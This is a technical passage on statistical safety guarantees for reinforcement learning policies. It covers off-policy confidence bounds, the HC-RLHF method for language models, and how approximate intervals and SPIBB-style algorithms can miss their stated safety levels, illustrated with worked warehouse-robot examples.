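All these bounds apply only to a policy chosen without looking at the test data. Splitting the data meets this condition because the algorithm fixes the candidate before it uses the second part. The company can use the second part only once, because if it adjusts a failed candidate and retests it on the same trajectories, it has used the test data to choose the policy.

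The alternative is a union bound. The company lists l candidates before seeing the data and tests each one on all the data at the stricter level δ/l. The probability that at least one bound fails is no more than the sum of their individual failure probabilities, l × δ/l = δ. This holds even if the errors are correlated, as they will be because the candidates share the same data. The algorithm can then return the best candidate that passes.

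The amount of data needed grows slowly as the level gets stricter, because δ appears inside a logarithm. With 20 candidates, each test runs at 0.25% instead of 5%. The rule of three becomes a rule of six, so the company needs about 6,000 injury-free shifts under each candidate instead of 3,000. With 1,000 candidates, it needs about 9,900 under each.

A split that keeps four fifths of the data for the test needs only about 3,750 shifts in total to leave 3,000 for testing, so splitting needs less data than the union bound when there are three or more candidates. But it tests only one policy, chosen from a fifth of the data, while the union bound allows every candidate to be tested. Splitting also works for a search over neural networks, where there is no short list of candidates to divide δ among. Some recent bounds remove the need to choose between the two approaches. *A Survey of Reinforcement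 Learning For Economics* (2026) describes a method that smooths the weights logarithmically and gives bounds that are valid for both selecting and evaluating a policy.

### What the proof assumes

The guarantee needs no model of the warehouse, but it does rest on several assumptions about the data.

- The trajectories are independent. If 3,000 shifts come from ten warehouses, and the layout of each warehouse largely determines whether the robot is dangerous there, the company has something closer to ten observations than 3,000. Theocharous and colleagues treat all of one user's visits to a website as a single trajectory, because separate visits by the same person are not independent.

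- The company knows the old policy's action probabilities. Suppose the logs give a probability of 0.5 for actions that the robot really took with probability 0.4. Each correct ratio is then 1.25 times the computed one, and over 20 such steps the correct weight is 87 times the computed weight.

- The old policy sometimes took every action that the candidate might take. This condition is known as overlapping support. If the old policy never reversed and the candidate reverses into someone on 10% of shifts, the logs contain no trace of those injuries, and the weighted cost leaves them out.

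- The environment stays the same. Thomas and colleagues acknowledge in *High Confidence Policy Improvement* that the guarantee is only approximate if the real problem departs from this. They add that advertisers commonly retrain their policies every day for this reason.

- The recorded cost is the harm that the user cares about. If workers report only half of all injuries, a policy that passes at c = 0.001 may really injure someone on one shift in 500.

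Missing support is less dangerous if the test uses the reversed scale. *High Confidence Off-Policy Evaluation* shows that missing support makes importance sampling underestimate the expected return, so a lower bound on the return remains valid. In the reversing example, the recorded shifts cover only 90% of what the candidate would do. The expected weighted score can't exceed 0.9, so the upper bound on the injury rate will almost always be around 0.1 or higher, and the candidate fails. Estimating injuries directly can instead make the injury rate look too low, which could let the candidate pass.

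### A version for language models

Chittepu and colleagues call their method for language models HC-RLHF (high-confidence RLHF). RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, trains a language model to give replies that people prefer. The average harmfulness score, which must not exceed τ, is taken over both prompts drawn from a fixed distribution and the randomness in the replies. The test needs no importance weights because the candidate can answer the test prompts without any user seeing the replies.

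The test uses an upper bound from Student's t-test. With 4,000 test prompts and δ = 0.1, the margin is about 2% of the standard deviation of the scores. The method is quasi-Seldonian because the t-test relies on an approximation, which is reasonable with so many prompts. An appendix shows how to use Hoeffding's inequality instead, which requires the scores to have known limits. The margin would then be about 1.7% of the full range of possible scores, which is usually much wider than the standard deviation.

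During training, the algorithm uses a pessimistic version of the constraint, with a wider margin than the final test, because repeated optimisation on the same prompts makes a candidate look safer than it is.

The cost model, which produces the harmfulness scores, learns from pairs of replies to the same prompt, with a label for the more harmful one. The larger the gap between two replies' scores, the higher the predicted probability that people would pick the higher-scoring one as more harmful. These comparisons determine only the differences between scores. Adding 5 to every score would leave the predictions unchanged, but it could move a language model's average score from one side of τ to the other. Safe RLHF, an earlier method, adds training terms that push harmful replies towards higher scores and harmless ones towards lower scores. Chittepu and colleagues leave these terms out, so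 it is hard to say what τ = 0 means in terms of actual harm. The guarantee is about the average score from this cost model, even where the scores are mistaken.

They tested HC-RLHF on three small models, Qwen2-1.5B, Qwen2.5-3B and Llama 3.2-3B. The 30 trials without a failure used only the smallest model. In a separate experiment with the Llama model, they set τ to 0, −4, −7, −9 and −12, where lower values require less harmful replies. HC-RLHF met all five limits, while Safe RLHF missed the two strictest. They did only one run at each setting, so the results can't establish a failure rate for either method.

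A GPT-4 model also compared replies to 100 new prompts, a check that doesn't depend on the cost model. For Llama, it rated HC-RLHF's reply less harmful than Safe RLHF's on 46 prompts and more harmful on 29, with 25 ties. If the two methods were equally good, a gap at least this large would appear by chance about 6% of the time. HC-RLHF also won on helpfulness, by 55 to 30. The results for Qwen2.5-3B were similar, at 49 to 33 on harmlessness and 57 to 29 on helpfulness.

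The assumption of an unchanged environment is harder to defend for a chatbot than for a warehouse. Chittepu and colleagues note that harmful prompts rare in training may become common, and that users may reword their requests to evade detection. A model can therefore pass the test on one mix of prompts and exceed τ on the mix its users send.

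## How far can approximate confidence intervals miss their stated level?

In the worst case, approximate confidence intervals can fall short of their stated level by any amount. Student's t-test and the bootstrap can give a "95%" bound that is wrong most of the time if the harm comes from a few heavily weighted trajectories that most data sets miss. Researchers still use these methods because exact bounds often need more data than they have.

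### Why use an approximate bound?

In *High Confidence Policy Improvement*, Thomas and colleagues ran their algorithm on mountain car with three bounds. With the exact bound, which caps the weighted returns, the algorithm needed 900 trajectories to produce a new policy, or 400 with an extra precaution against overfitting. With the bootstrap, as few as 50 could be enough.

The gap was wider in a regression problem from the *Science* supplement. Thomas and colleagues simulated job applicants and looked for a formula that predicts aptitude from résumés without favouring one group. The algorithm needed about 300,000 applicants to return a formula more than half the time with Hoeffding's inequality, but only about 10,000 with the t-test.

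The t-test treats the average of n values as if it followed a normal distribution exactly. Its upper bound is

(average of the Xᵢ) + t × s/√n

where s is the standard deviation in the data and t is about 1.65 for 95% confidence in a large sample. The central limit theorem makes this accurate eventually, but how soon depends on how skewed the values are.

The bootstrap uses resampling instead of the normal curve. The algorithm draws n trajectories from its data set, allowing repeats, and computes their average. It does this 2,000 times and takes the value that 5% of the averages fall below as the 95% lower bound. The bias-corrected and accelerated version, BCa, adjusts that cut-off to allow for skewness.

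A model-based bootstrap fits a model of the environment to each resampled data set and simulates the new policy inside it. *Bootstrapping with Models* introduced this method for off-policy bounds. The method needs no importance weights, so its estimates vary less. But if the type of model can't represent the real environment, the estimates converge to a wrong value, however much data there is. The paper also adds a "weighted doubly robust" version, which avoids this permanent bias by using the model only to reduce the variance of an importance sampling estimate.

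In the 2015 paper, a "semi-safe" algorithm is one whose guarantee depends on a false but reasonable assumption. "Quasi-Seldonian" extends this idea to the general framework of 2019. The *Science* supplement adds that researchers should state the false assumptions and that the failure rate should stay close to δ or below it on most problems. It also says they shouldn't call a t-test algorithm fully Seldonian by declaring that it applies only to normally distributed averages, since real averages are never exactly normal.

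Both papers defend these methods on the grounds that medical research relies on the same tools. The 2015 paper cites studies that predict coronary heart disease. This defence is only partial, because such studies record their participants' outcomes directly, whereas an importance-weighted cost can be a hundred times larger than any cost that occurred. Thomas and colleagues also argue that assuming normality may matter less than assuming an unchanging environment. That may be true in advertising, but an algorithm that makes both assumptions is exposed to errors from both.

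The t-test remains common. *Fair Representation Learning with Controllable High Confidence Guarantees via Adversarial Inference* (2025) uses it to build confidence intervals and warns that the guarantees hold only if the sample is large enough.

### A 95% bound that fails 61% of the time

Suppose the existing warehouse policy reverses without checking on one shift in 1,000, and the candidate policy would do so on one shift in ten. Reversing without checking always injures someone, and nothing else causes injuries. The candidate's injury rate is therefore 0.1 per shift, a hundred times the threshold of 0.001.

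In the old logs, a shift with unchecked reversing has a weight of 0.1/0.001 = 100 and a cost of 1, so its weighted cost is 100. Every other shift has a weighted cost of 0. The expected weighted cost is 0.001 × 100 = 0.1, which equals the new policy's expected cost.

The company now tests the candidate on 500 recorded shifts. The probability that none of them includes unchecked reversing is 0.999⁵⁰⁰, or 61%. In that case the average and standard deviation are both 0, so the t-test's upper bound is also 0, and the algorithm returns a policy that injures someone on one shift in ten. The bootstrap's upper bound is 0 too, because every resample of 500 zeros contains only zeros.

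If the logs contain one such shift, the average rises to 0.2, the upper bound rises to 0.53, and the candidate fails the test. The nominal 95% bound is therefore wrong in 61% of data sets.

Exact bounds would have protected the company. For 500 zeros and a largest possible value of 100, Hoeffding's inequality gives an upper bound of 5.5, the empirical Bernstein bound gives 1.7, and the binomial calculation gives 0.6. The first two are useless as estimates, since an injury rate can't exceed 1, but with any of the three, the algorithm would have returned No Solution Found.

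More data helps, though not steadily:

| Recorded shifts | Data sets in which the t-test's 95% upper bound is too low |
|---|---|
| 500 | 61% |
| 1,000 | 37% |
| 2,000 | 14% |
| 3,000 | 20% |
| 10,000 | 7% |

The failure rate rises between 2,000 and 3,000 shifts because each case of unchecked reversing adds less to the average when there are more shifts. One case is enough to lift the bound above 0.1 with 2,000 shifts, but it takes two with 3,000.

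Rarer events make the problem worse. Suppose the old policy reversed without checking on one shift in 10,000. The weight would be 1,000 and the mean would still be 0.1, but 95% of 500-shift data sets would contain no such event, so the "95%" bound would be right in only 5% of them.

An algorithm is also more likely than chance to propose such a policy, because an action that the old policy rarely tried looks harmless if it happened to cause no recorded harm.

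### Why costs and returns differ

Suppose the same numbers were returns, so that a trajectory is worth 100 with probability 0.001 and otherwise nothing, and the safety test needed a lower bound on the mean. With 500 trajectories, the t-test's 95% lower bound exceeds the true mean only if the rare value turns up at least four times. This happens in about 0.2% of data sets, compared with the earlier failure rate of 61%, even though the distribution and the test are the same.

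The average and the standard deviation err in the same direction. When the sample lacks the rare large values, both are too small, so an upper bound ends up far below the true mean, while a lower bound only becomes more cautious. When the sample contains too many large values, the average is too high, but the standard deviation is also large, and the wide margin helps keep the lower bound below the true mean.

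Much of the early work is on the cautious side. *High Confidence Policy Improvement* scales every return to between 0 and 1 and computes lower bounds. Theocharous and colleagues count accepted recommendations, which can't be negative either. *Diverse Exploration for Fast and Safe Policy Improvement* (Cohen, Yu and Wright, 2018) also scales returns to this range, and it uses the t-test because it performs well and is fast to compute.

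*Bootstrapping with Models* reports that preliminary experiments without scaled returns produced overconfident bounds for importance sampling. In mountain car, each step earns a reward of −1, so unscaled returns are negative. Most importance weights are close to zero, which pulls the average return up towards zero and makes the new policy look better than it is.

The insulin algorithm in the *Science* paper is exposed to this problem because it applies t-test lower bounds to weighted harm scores, which are zero or negative. A lower bound on such a score is equivalent to an upper bound on the amount of harm. The algorithm reduces the danger by choosing among probability distributions over dosing policies, so each day's weight is a single ratio instead of a product over many steps. That ratio can still be large, as in the reversing example.

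Chittepu and colleagues also use a t-test to put an upper bound on a cost, but without importance weights. A type of reply that appears once in 10,000 prompts would have to score 1,000 points above the rest to raise the average by 0.1. If the cost model's scores stay within a moderate range, skewness is therefore a smaller worry for their bound than for an importance-weighted one.

Flipping the scale, so that a shift without an injury scores 1 and any other scores 0, helps the t-test as well as the exact bound. Shifts without unchecked reversing have a weight of 0.9/0.999, or about 0.901. If the logs contain only such shifts, the lower bound on the candidate's score is 0.901, which gives an upper bound of 0.099 on its injury rate. The true rate is 0.1, so the bound is wrong by less than 0.001. This still happens in 61% of data sets, but the candidate fails the test, so the failure rate alone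 doesn't show how dangerous an approximate bound is.

### Measured error rates

*High Confidence Policy Improvement* compares its three bounds on samples from a gamma distribution, a skewed distribution of positive numbers. Each sample had between 20 and 2,000 values, and the test was repeated 100,000 times. The exact bound was never wrong. The t-test was wrong less than 5% of the time in small samples, and its error rate approached 5% in large ones. BCa's error rate stayed close to 5% at all sample sizes.

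Thomas and colleagues describe this gamma distribution's tail as similar to that of importance-weighted returns, but it is much lighter than the tail of some of their own data. A value ten times the mean has a probability of about one in 20 million, whereas the largest of 100,000 weighted returns in their earlier mountain car data was more than 1,600 times the average. The comparison also covers only lower bounds. By a standard correction for skewness, a t-test upper bound computed from 20 values of this distribution would be wrong about 8% of the time.

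The error rates below 0.6% in that paper's policy improvement experiments measure how often the algorithm returned an unsafe policy, not how often its bound was wrong. A wrong bound doesn't always lead to an unsafe policy. If a candidate is much better than the baseline, accepting it is the right decision even when the lower bound is above its true performance.

Quasi-Seldonian methods have performed well without importance weights. The *Science* paper tested classifiers under five definitions of fairness, with 250 trials at each training set size. The t-test version stayed below the permitted 5% failure rate under all five definitions.

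*Bootstrapping with Models* measured how often its own lower bounds were too high. It used 400 repetitions on mountain car and 100 on a task in which a moving point must avoid cliffs. On mountain car, the model-based and doubly robust bounds failed much less often than 5% of the time. With only two trajectories, the failure rates of all the methods could exceed 5%. The cliff results are less precise, since with 100 repetitions, the measured failure rate of a method whose true rate is 5% would typically fall between 1% and 9%.

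The paper also tests the cliff task with a type of model that can't represent the true motion. The model-based bound settled at a value that was too low, which is wasteful but safe. The paper warns that a wrong model could just as well make the bound too high. It derives a limit on the size of this bias, but the limit depends on the largest possible return and is too loose to subtract from the bound in practice.

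In small samples, the doubly robust estimate is biased towards the old policy's performance. If the old policy is better, the lower bound on the new one can be too high. The paper argues that this is harmless when the only question is whether to switch, because an estimate pulled towards the old policy's value should still fall below it, so the test won't favour the worse policy. This argument doesn't apply when the new policy is compared with a fixed threshold c, or when the harm is something other than a low return.

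Approximate bounds can also be too cautious to be useful. Radi, Hanna and colleagues (2022), in *Safe Evaluation For Offline Learning*, trained mountain car policies on data from a partly trained controller and tested them after each of up to ten rounds. They used 280 of each round's 300 trajectories for the test. A bootstrap based on weighted importance sampling, which divides by the sum of the weights, never detected that a new policy was better. The model-based and doubly robust bootstraps did detect improvement, by the fourth round for one of the learning methods.

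Studies of other estimators show the same dependence on the amount and kind of data. *Bootstrapping Fitted Q-Evaluation for Off-Policy Inference* (2021) examined intervals built on fitted Q-evaluation, which estimates a policy's long-run return by repeated regression. The intervals were too narrow with 10 episodes, but their coverage approached the stated level as the number of episodes grew. The paper recommends using the method with more than 50 episodes, which suits its test problems, but a bootstrap would still fail in the reversing robot example with ten times as many.

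*Statistical Bootstrapping for Uncertainty Estimation in Off-Policy Evaluation* (2020) proves that the ordinary bootstrap is valid for estimates based directly on a model or value function if there is enough data and it covers the relevant situations well enough. The paper adds that these conditions often fail in practice. Its remedies performed well in experiments, but they can bias the intervals or make them too wide, and the paper says they aren't foolproof.

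A more accurate estimate doesn't always come with a more reliable interval. *Kernel weighted importance sampling for off-policy evaluation in contextual bandits* (2026) studies problems with a single decision per episode and introduces an estimator that reduces error partly by accepting some bias. Resampling reproduces that bias, so the bootstrap interval is centred away from the true value. As conditions became harder, the interval's coverage fell faster than the estimator's accuracy.

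### Warning signs and clipped weights

A common diagnostic for importance sampling is the effective sample size:

(sum of the weights)² / (sum of the squared weights)

The effective sample size estimates how many equally weighted trajectories would be as informative as the weighted ones. A low value means a few trajectories dominate the estimate.

In the reversing example, the effective sample size is misleading. If the 500 shifts include no unchecked reversing, the t-test fails, yet every weight is 0.901 and the effective sample size is 500, the highest possible value. If one such shift appears, the effective sample size falls to 29, although the upper bound is now correct. A low value is a good reason for suspicion, but we can't conclude from a high one that the data include the trajectories that matter.

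The average weight is more informative here. Its mean over repeated data sets must be 1, but in the misleading logs it is 0.901. The missing 0.099 is roughly the share of the candidate's behaviour that the logs don't contain. If the weights were more variable, though, a gap of that size could easily be noise.

The company knows both policies, so it can also find the largest possible weight before looking at any outcomes. If that weight is 100 and falls on an event expected once in 1,000 shifts, 500 shifts are too few. The check is less useful for long trajectories, because almost any candidate would fail it.

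Many practitioners make their estimates more stable by clipping large weights, replacing any weight above some limit with the limit. Like the cap in the exact bound, clipping keeps a lower bound on returns valid but can invalidate an upper bound on costs. With a limit of 10, the weighted cost of a shift with unchecked reversing drops from 100 to 10, and the expected weighted cost drops from 0.1 to 0.01. As the company collects more logs, its upper bound settles near 0.01, a tenth of the true injury rate. With a threshold of 0.02, the algorithm would then accept the candidate almost every time, whereas without clipping it would eventually have had enough data to reject it.

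The company can repair the bound by counting all the weight removed by clipping as harm. The average weight after clipping is 0.91, so clipping has removed 0.09 of the total. If all the removed weight came from trajectories that ended in an injury, the candidate's injury rate would be 0.01 + 0.09 = 0.1. That is the true rate here, and this calculation can never give a rate that is too low. Clipping on the reversed scale gives the same result. The company still needs a valid confidence bound on these averages, but clipping gives the values a much smaller range.

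### Newer intervals

*PERRY* (Mandyam, Meng and colleagues, 2025) is one of several recent methods that aim for better coverage without needing as much data as the older exact bounds. It adds synthetic trajectories from a generative model to the real ones. One of its two methods estimates a policy's average performance from the synthetic trajectories and uses the real ones to correct the bias. In tests on inventory control, robotics, sepsis treatment and hospital records, PERRY's intervals consistently contained the true value, while those from earlier methods that use synthetic data did not. The proofs give the stated coverage either in the limit of unlimited data or, for finite samples, within a small margin of error.

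Their other method estimates performance from a particular starting state, such as a given stage of a disease. It uses conformal prediction, which turns past errors into a range for the next one. The range is meant to have probability 1−α of containing the difference in return between a real trajectory and a synthetic one, where α plays the role of δ. That probability applies to individual trajectories, but Mandyam and colleagues use the range to build an interval for an average, which can fail when rare values are very large. In the reversing example, a range containing only zero would cover 99.9% of the weighted costs but not their mean of 0.1.

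Other conformal methods cover only individual outcomes. *PAC Off-Policy Prediction of Contextual Bandits* (2025) gives finite-sample guarantees for single decisions. *Conformal Prediction Beyond the Horizon* (2025) handles policies that run indefinitely, but its off-policy guarantee holds only asymptotically. Coverage falls below the stated level to the extent that the estimated importance weights or return distribution are wrong.

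For expected values, the survey *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) discusses "minimax value intervals", which can be valid in finite samples under mild conditions. It recommends off-policy intervals as a check before deployment. The betting bounds of 2025 and 2026 are also valid in finite samples.

Even these methods can't correct for trajectories missing from the logs. If all 500 weighted costs are zero and their possible maximum is 100, the strongest permitted bet gives a 95% upper bound of 0.6, the same as the binomial calculation. No valid method that assumes only this range can give a smaller upper bound, because a policy with an expected cost just under 0.6 could produce 500 zeros slightly more than 5% of the time.

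## What does safe policy improvement with baseline bootstrapping guarantee?

Safe policy improvement with baseline bootstrapping (SPIBB) guarantees that, with probability at least 1−δ over the random draw of the dataset, the new policy's expected return is at most ζ below the baseline policy's. To make ζ small, the data must contain millions of records of each action that the algorithm changes. In their main experiments, Laroche and colleagues let the algorithm change an action after roughly 5 to 20 records. With so few records, ζ is more than a hundred times the highest possible return, so the theorem can't explain why their policies were nearly always safe.

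### Copy where data are scarce

Instead of accepting or rejecting a whole policy, SPIBB decides separately for each state-action pair, meaning one action in one state, whether to keep the baseline's behaviour:

1. Estimate a model of the environment. For each pair, count how often each next state followed, and treat those shares as probabilities.

2. Mark every pair that appears in the data fewer than N∧ times. The user chooses N∧.

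3. Give each marked action the same probability that the baseline gives it.

4. In each state, give all the remaining probability to the unmarked action with the highest estimated value. These values depend on what the policy does later, so repeat this step until the policy stops changing.

"Bootstrapping" here means falling back on the baseline. It has nothing to do with the resampling bootstrap used for confidence intervals.

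Suppose a warehouse robot earns a reward of 1 for delivering a parcel, discounted by γ = 0.95 per step. At a junction, the baseline policy takes the short aisle with probability 0.9 and the long aisle with probability 0.1. Each aisle can lead to the loading bay, where the estimated value is 0.9, or to a blockage, where it is 0.4.

The logs contain 30 trips through the short aisle, 24 of which reached the bay, so its estimated value is 0.95 × (0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.4) = 0.76. They contain only four trips through the long aisle, all successful, so its estimated value is 0.95 × 0.9 = 0.855. An algorithm that maximizes estimated value would always take the long aisle. But if the long aisle's true success rate is 0.6, its true value is only 0.665, and all four trips would still succeed 13% of the time.

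With N∧ = 10, SPIBB marks the long aisle and copies its baseline probability of 0.1. The other 0.9 has to go to the short aisle, so the policy at this junction doesn't change. If later logs contain 12 trips through the long aisle and 7 successes, its estimated value falls to about 0.66. Both aisles then have enough records, and SPIBB's policy always takes the short one.

With two actions, a single marked action fixes the whole state. With more actions, SPIBB can change part of it, as in this example from Laroche and colleagues, where the data contain too few records of actions 1 and 4:

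| Action | Estimated value | Baseline | SPIBB | Relaxed variant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (marked) | 1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 0.4 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 3 | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.8 |
| 4 (marked) | 4 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 |

SPIBB moves probability from action 2 to action 3 and leaves the probabilities of the marked actions unchanged, even though action 4 looks best. The relaxed variant, which has no safety guarantee, may lower the probability of a marked action but not raise it, so it also drops action 1.

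### The theorem

Write J(π) for a policy's expected return in the real environment and Ĵ(π) for its expected return in the estimated model. The safety theorem, Theorem 2 in the paper, states that with probability at least 1−δ,

J(new policy) ≥ J(baseline) − ζ

where

ζ = (4V_max / (1−γ)) × √( (2/N∧) × ln(2|X||A|2^|X| / δ) ) − [Ĵ(new policy) − Ĵ(baseline)]

|X| is the number of states, |A| is the number of actions, and V_max is an upper limit on the size of any expected return. The first part of ζ is a statistical term that allows for errors in the model. The second part subtracts the improvement that the model predicts. If the predicted improvement is larger than the statistical term, ζ is negative and the theorem guarantees a real gain.

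The probability 1−δ is over the randomness in the data, as in the Seldonian constraint, although Laroche and colleagues describe their bounds as Bayesian. The data determine the estimated model, the marked pairs, the new policy and the predicted improvement. J already averages over the randomness in trajectories, and the margin ζ is the loss permitted in that average. If the baseline's expected return is 0.4 and ζ is 0.1, a policy with an expected return of 0.3 counts as a success.

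The guarantee covers only the return, and it is relative to the baseline rather than to a fixed threshold c. If the baseline robot often injures people, the new one may too.

SPIBB doesn't need to split its data, because the statistical term limits the model's error for all unmarked pairs at once and so applies to any policy the search might choose. This generality loosens the bound, partly through the factor 2^|X|, which appears because the proof has to cover every possible set of next states.

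The marked pairs need a different argument because the model may be badly wrong about them. The proof treats each stretch of copied behaviour as part of the environment. The baseline generated the logs, so they contain such stretches in the right proportions. This step requires that the baseline collected the data and that the algorithm has access to the baseline's action probabilities.

### Millions of records per action

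Laroche and colleagues first consider the simpler case in which every pair is well sampled and nothing needs copying. They build on a bound by Petrik and colleagues, in which the possible loss from trusting a model depends on the model's largest error at any pair. The requirement is that every pair appears at least this many times:

N∧ = (8V_max² / (ζ²(1−γ)²)) × ln(2|X||A|2^|X| / δ)

Take 25 states, 4 actions, V_max = 1, γ = 0.95, ζ = 0.1 and δ = 0.05:

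- The logarithm is ln(2 × 25 × 4 × 2²⁵ / 0.05), or about 25.6.

- The factor in front is 8 / (0.01 × 0.0025) = 320,000.

- Their product is about 8.2 million records per pair, or 820 million for all 100 pairs.

The paper's experiments on a problem of this size used data sets of at most 10,000 trajectories, so each trajectory would have had to visit every pair 820 times.

As with the earlier bounds, δ matters much less than the margin. Accepting a 50% chance of failure would lower this number only to 7.5 million. Raising the discount factor γ from 0.95 to 0.99, which gives distant rewards more weight, multiplies the requirement by 25. In long problems, this requirement is still better than that of importance sampling, which can grow exponentially with the planning horizon.

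SPIBB needs enough records only for the state-action pairs it changes, so an action that nobody tried doesn't invalidate the guarantee. However, its theorem has a larger constant, 32 instead of 8. If we ignore the predicted improvement, which nobody knows in advance, the theorem requires about 33 million records of each pair SPIBB changes. Laroche and colleagues suspect that a factor of two in the proof is unnecessary. Removing it would bring the requirement back to 8.2 million, but they haven't proved that it can be removed.

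The same formula gives the margin for the thresholds in their experiments:

| N∧ | Statistical term of ζ |
|---|---|
| 5 | 256 |
| 10 | 181 |
| 20 | 128 |

Returns in this problem lie between 0 and 1, so no policy could lose more than 1, and the predicted improvement can't reduce ζ by more than 1. The theorem holds at these thresholds, but it would also hold for the worst possible policy. Guaranteeing a loss of less than 1 would require an N∧ of about 330,000.

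At N∧ = 10, the proof limits the error in each of the model's estimated distributions over next states to 2.26, measured as the sum of the absolute differences in probability. Two probability distributions can never differ by more than 2 on this measure, so even the worst possible estimate would satisfy the limit.

### The worst 1% of training runs

Laroche and colleagues tested SPIBB on a grid of 25 cells, where an agent receives a reward of 1 for going from one corner to the opposite one. The agent moves in the direction it chooses 75% of the time, sideways 20% and backwards 5%. The baseline's expected return is 0.4, and the best possible is 0.6. They generated a data set with the baseline, trained a policy on it with each algorithm, and computed each policy's performance. They repeated this 100,000 times, with data sets ranging from 10 to 10,000 trajectories.

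"Safe Policy Improvement with Baseline Bootstrapping" reports the 1%-CVaR as well as the mean performance. CVaR, or conditional value at risk, is the average of the worst outcomes. Here an outcome is one training run, so the 1%-CVaR averages the expected returns of the worst 1,000 policies out of 100,000 and measures the effect of unlucky data.

CVaR can also be computed over the episodes of a single policy, and the result can be very different from CVaR over training runs. Suppose all 100,000 runs produced the same policy, and it crashed in one episode out of 100. The 1%-CVaR over training runs would equal the policy's average return, which gives crashes no extra weight, while the 1%-CVaR over episodes would be the average return of the crashes alone.

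Training runs are the right unit for the question that δ addresses. If the 1%-CVaR is above the baseline, fewer than 1% of the data sets led to a policy worse than the baseline. SPIBB met this standard on the grid, with a slight exception for low values of N∧ and data sets of only 10 trajectories. The relaxed variant stayed above the baseline and performed better overall.

An ordinary algorithm that treats the estimated model as correct improved on the baseline on average, but its worst 1% of runs performed very poorly, sometimes even with large data sets. The baseline takes some actions so rarely that a large data set may contain only one or two records of them, and one lucky record can make such an action look excellent.

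"Safe Policy Improvement with Baseline Bootstrapping" also tests SPIBB on randomly generated environments, with baselines of varying quality. When the baseline was close to optimal, and so hard to improve safely, only the SPIBB algorithms were safe as measured by the 1%-CVaR. When the baseline was poor, almost any change was an improvement, so the ordinary algorithm did better in both average performance and safety, while SPIBB was too cautious on small data sets.

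Laroche and colleagues also say that the theorem predicts some loss relative to a near-optimal baseline, because it guarantees only that the new policy is at most ζ worse. But with thresholds this low, ζ is so large that a loss of any size would be consistent with the theorem.

### How fair was the comparison?

Laroche and colleagues compared their approach with, among other methods, the importance sampling method from *High Confidence Policy Improvement*. They used its t-test version because they found the exact bound too conservative and the bootstrap too slow. They tried values of δ from 0.1 to 1 and reported the results for 0.9, which requires only 10% confidence, because they judged it the best compromise between performance and safety. The method was still nearly safe on the grid, but its return was well below optimal.

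This choice gave the competitor a fair chance to find improvements. But the results don't show how the method would perform at δ = 0.05, the kind of setting someone who wanted a guarantee would choose.

The other methods also worked best with settings far from those their theory requires. One subtracts a penalty from the reward of rarely tried actions. In theory, the penalty should be about 100 divided by the square root of the number of records, but the best results came from replacing the 100 with 0.003. Another method optimises for the worst environment consistent with the data, then applies a safety test. The resulting policy failed this test every time, so the full method would always have returned the baseline. Laroche and colleagues report the method's results without the test, and these were worse than the ordinary algorithm's.

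### Why was SPIBB safe with so little data?

The algorithm's design comes from the theorem, whose proof requires the policy to match the baseline wherever records are scarce. This keeps the algorithm from exploiting lucky records. The theorem also correctly implies that a higher N∧ makes the algorithm more cautious. But at N∧ = 10 the theorem does not bound the failure rate, so the evidence that failures are rare comes entirely from the experiments and applies to environments like the ones tested.

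The relaxed variant has no guarantee but was usually safer, which is further evidence that the guarantee wasn't what kept the policies safe. It was probably safer because a reasonable baseline seldom takes bad actions. An action with few records is therefore often a bad one, and lowering its probability tends to help.

Another experiment supports this. Laroche and colleagues collected data with a policy that chose actions at random, but kept the same baseline for copying. How often an action appeared in the data was then unrelated to how good it was, and the relaxed variant lost its advantage. Neither version was completely safe when N∧ was 10 or below and the data set had 20 trajectories or fewer.

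"Safe Policy Improvement with Baseline Bootstrapping" also applies the idea to a simulated helicopter with continuous positions and speeds, using a neural network. Positions never repeat exactly, so this version counts similar situations instead. In 300 training runs, the average over the worst 10% was better than the baseline when N∧ was at least 8. The theorem assumes a finite number of states, so it doesn't cover this version.

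### A softer rule with a faulty proof

When N∧ is 10, SPIBB treats a state-action pair with nine records the same as one with none. Soft-SPIBB, which Nadjahi and colleagues introduced in 2019, replaces this cut-off with a limit on total change, which the user sets through a parameter ε. The policy may change anywhere, but changes to poorly sampled actions count more toward the limit.

Scholl, Dietrich and colleagues showed in *Safe Policy Improvement Approaches and their Limitations* (2022) that the safety proof for Soft-SPIBB relies on an assumption that can fail. The proof assumes that uncertainty doesn't grow too quickly from one step to the next, meaning that the average uncertainty about the next state-action pair is less than 1/γ times the uncertainty about the current one.

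Their counterexample is a state with one action that leads to n final states with equal probability. If the data contain 100 visits to the first state and n is 2, each final state gets about 50. Uncertainty is proportional to one over the square root of the count, so it is larger at each final state by a factor of about √2, or 1.41. With γ = 0.95, the assumption allows a factor of only 1.05. Two final states are enough to break the assumption whenever γ is above 0.71. Scholl and colleagues also checked the random environments that Nadjahi and colleagues had used. For discount factors above 0.6, they found no baseline and data set that satisfied the assumption everywhere.

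The repaired guarantee adds the condition that, in every state, the new policy must favour actions that did at least as well on average in the records as the baseline's usual mix. With probability at least 1−δ, the loss is then at most εG_max/(1−γ), where G_max is the largest possible size of a return. The proof assumes that the returns recorded for each state-action pair are independent, which is hard to ensure when they come from overlapping parts of one long run.

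Scholl and colleagues then tested whether the repaired guarantee is useful. In their test, a boat gets more reward the closer it stays to a waterfall, but has to start again if it goes over. The baseline scored 29.5, and they chose ε to guarantee a score of at least 21.5. With 5,000 steps of data, the worst 1% of runs averaged 29.6, so the algorithm had barely changed the baseline. With a million steps, that average rose to 32.1, or 35.4 with an empirical Bernstein bound instead of Hoeffding's. Every run met the guaranteed minimum.

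This test excludes SPIBB because the same guarantee would have required an N∧ of about 2 million. At that threshold, SPIBB would have copied the baseline everywhere, even with 10 million steps of data.

In a separate comparison, each algorithm was tuned for performance alone. The best setting for all the Soft-SPIBB versions was δ = 1, which corresponds to a confidence level of zero.

### Reducing the data requirement

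*More for Less* (Wienhöft, Suilen and colleagues, 2023) removes the factor 2^|X| from the proof. That factor allows for an action leading to any state, but a move on the grid has at most four outcomes. The paper rewrites each step as a chain of yes-or-no questions, such as whether the agent reached the first cell and, if not, whether it reached the second. Each question has only two answers, so the proof no longer needs the large factor. The rewriting is used only in the proof and doesn't change the algorithm.

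In the example with 25 states, this lowers the requirement from 33 million records per pair to 18 million. A second version, which uses the beta distribution to calculate the error in each yes-or-no probability, lowers it to about 13 million. The gain is larger when there are more states, because the new requirement grows with the logarithm of the number of states, while the old one grows roughly in proportion to it. Wienhöft and colleagues acknowledge that a requirement of more than 10 million records per pair is still infeasible.

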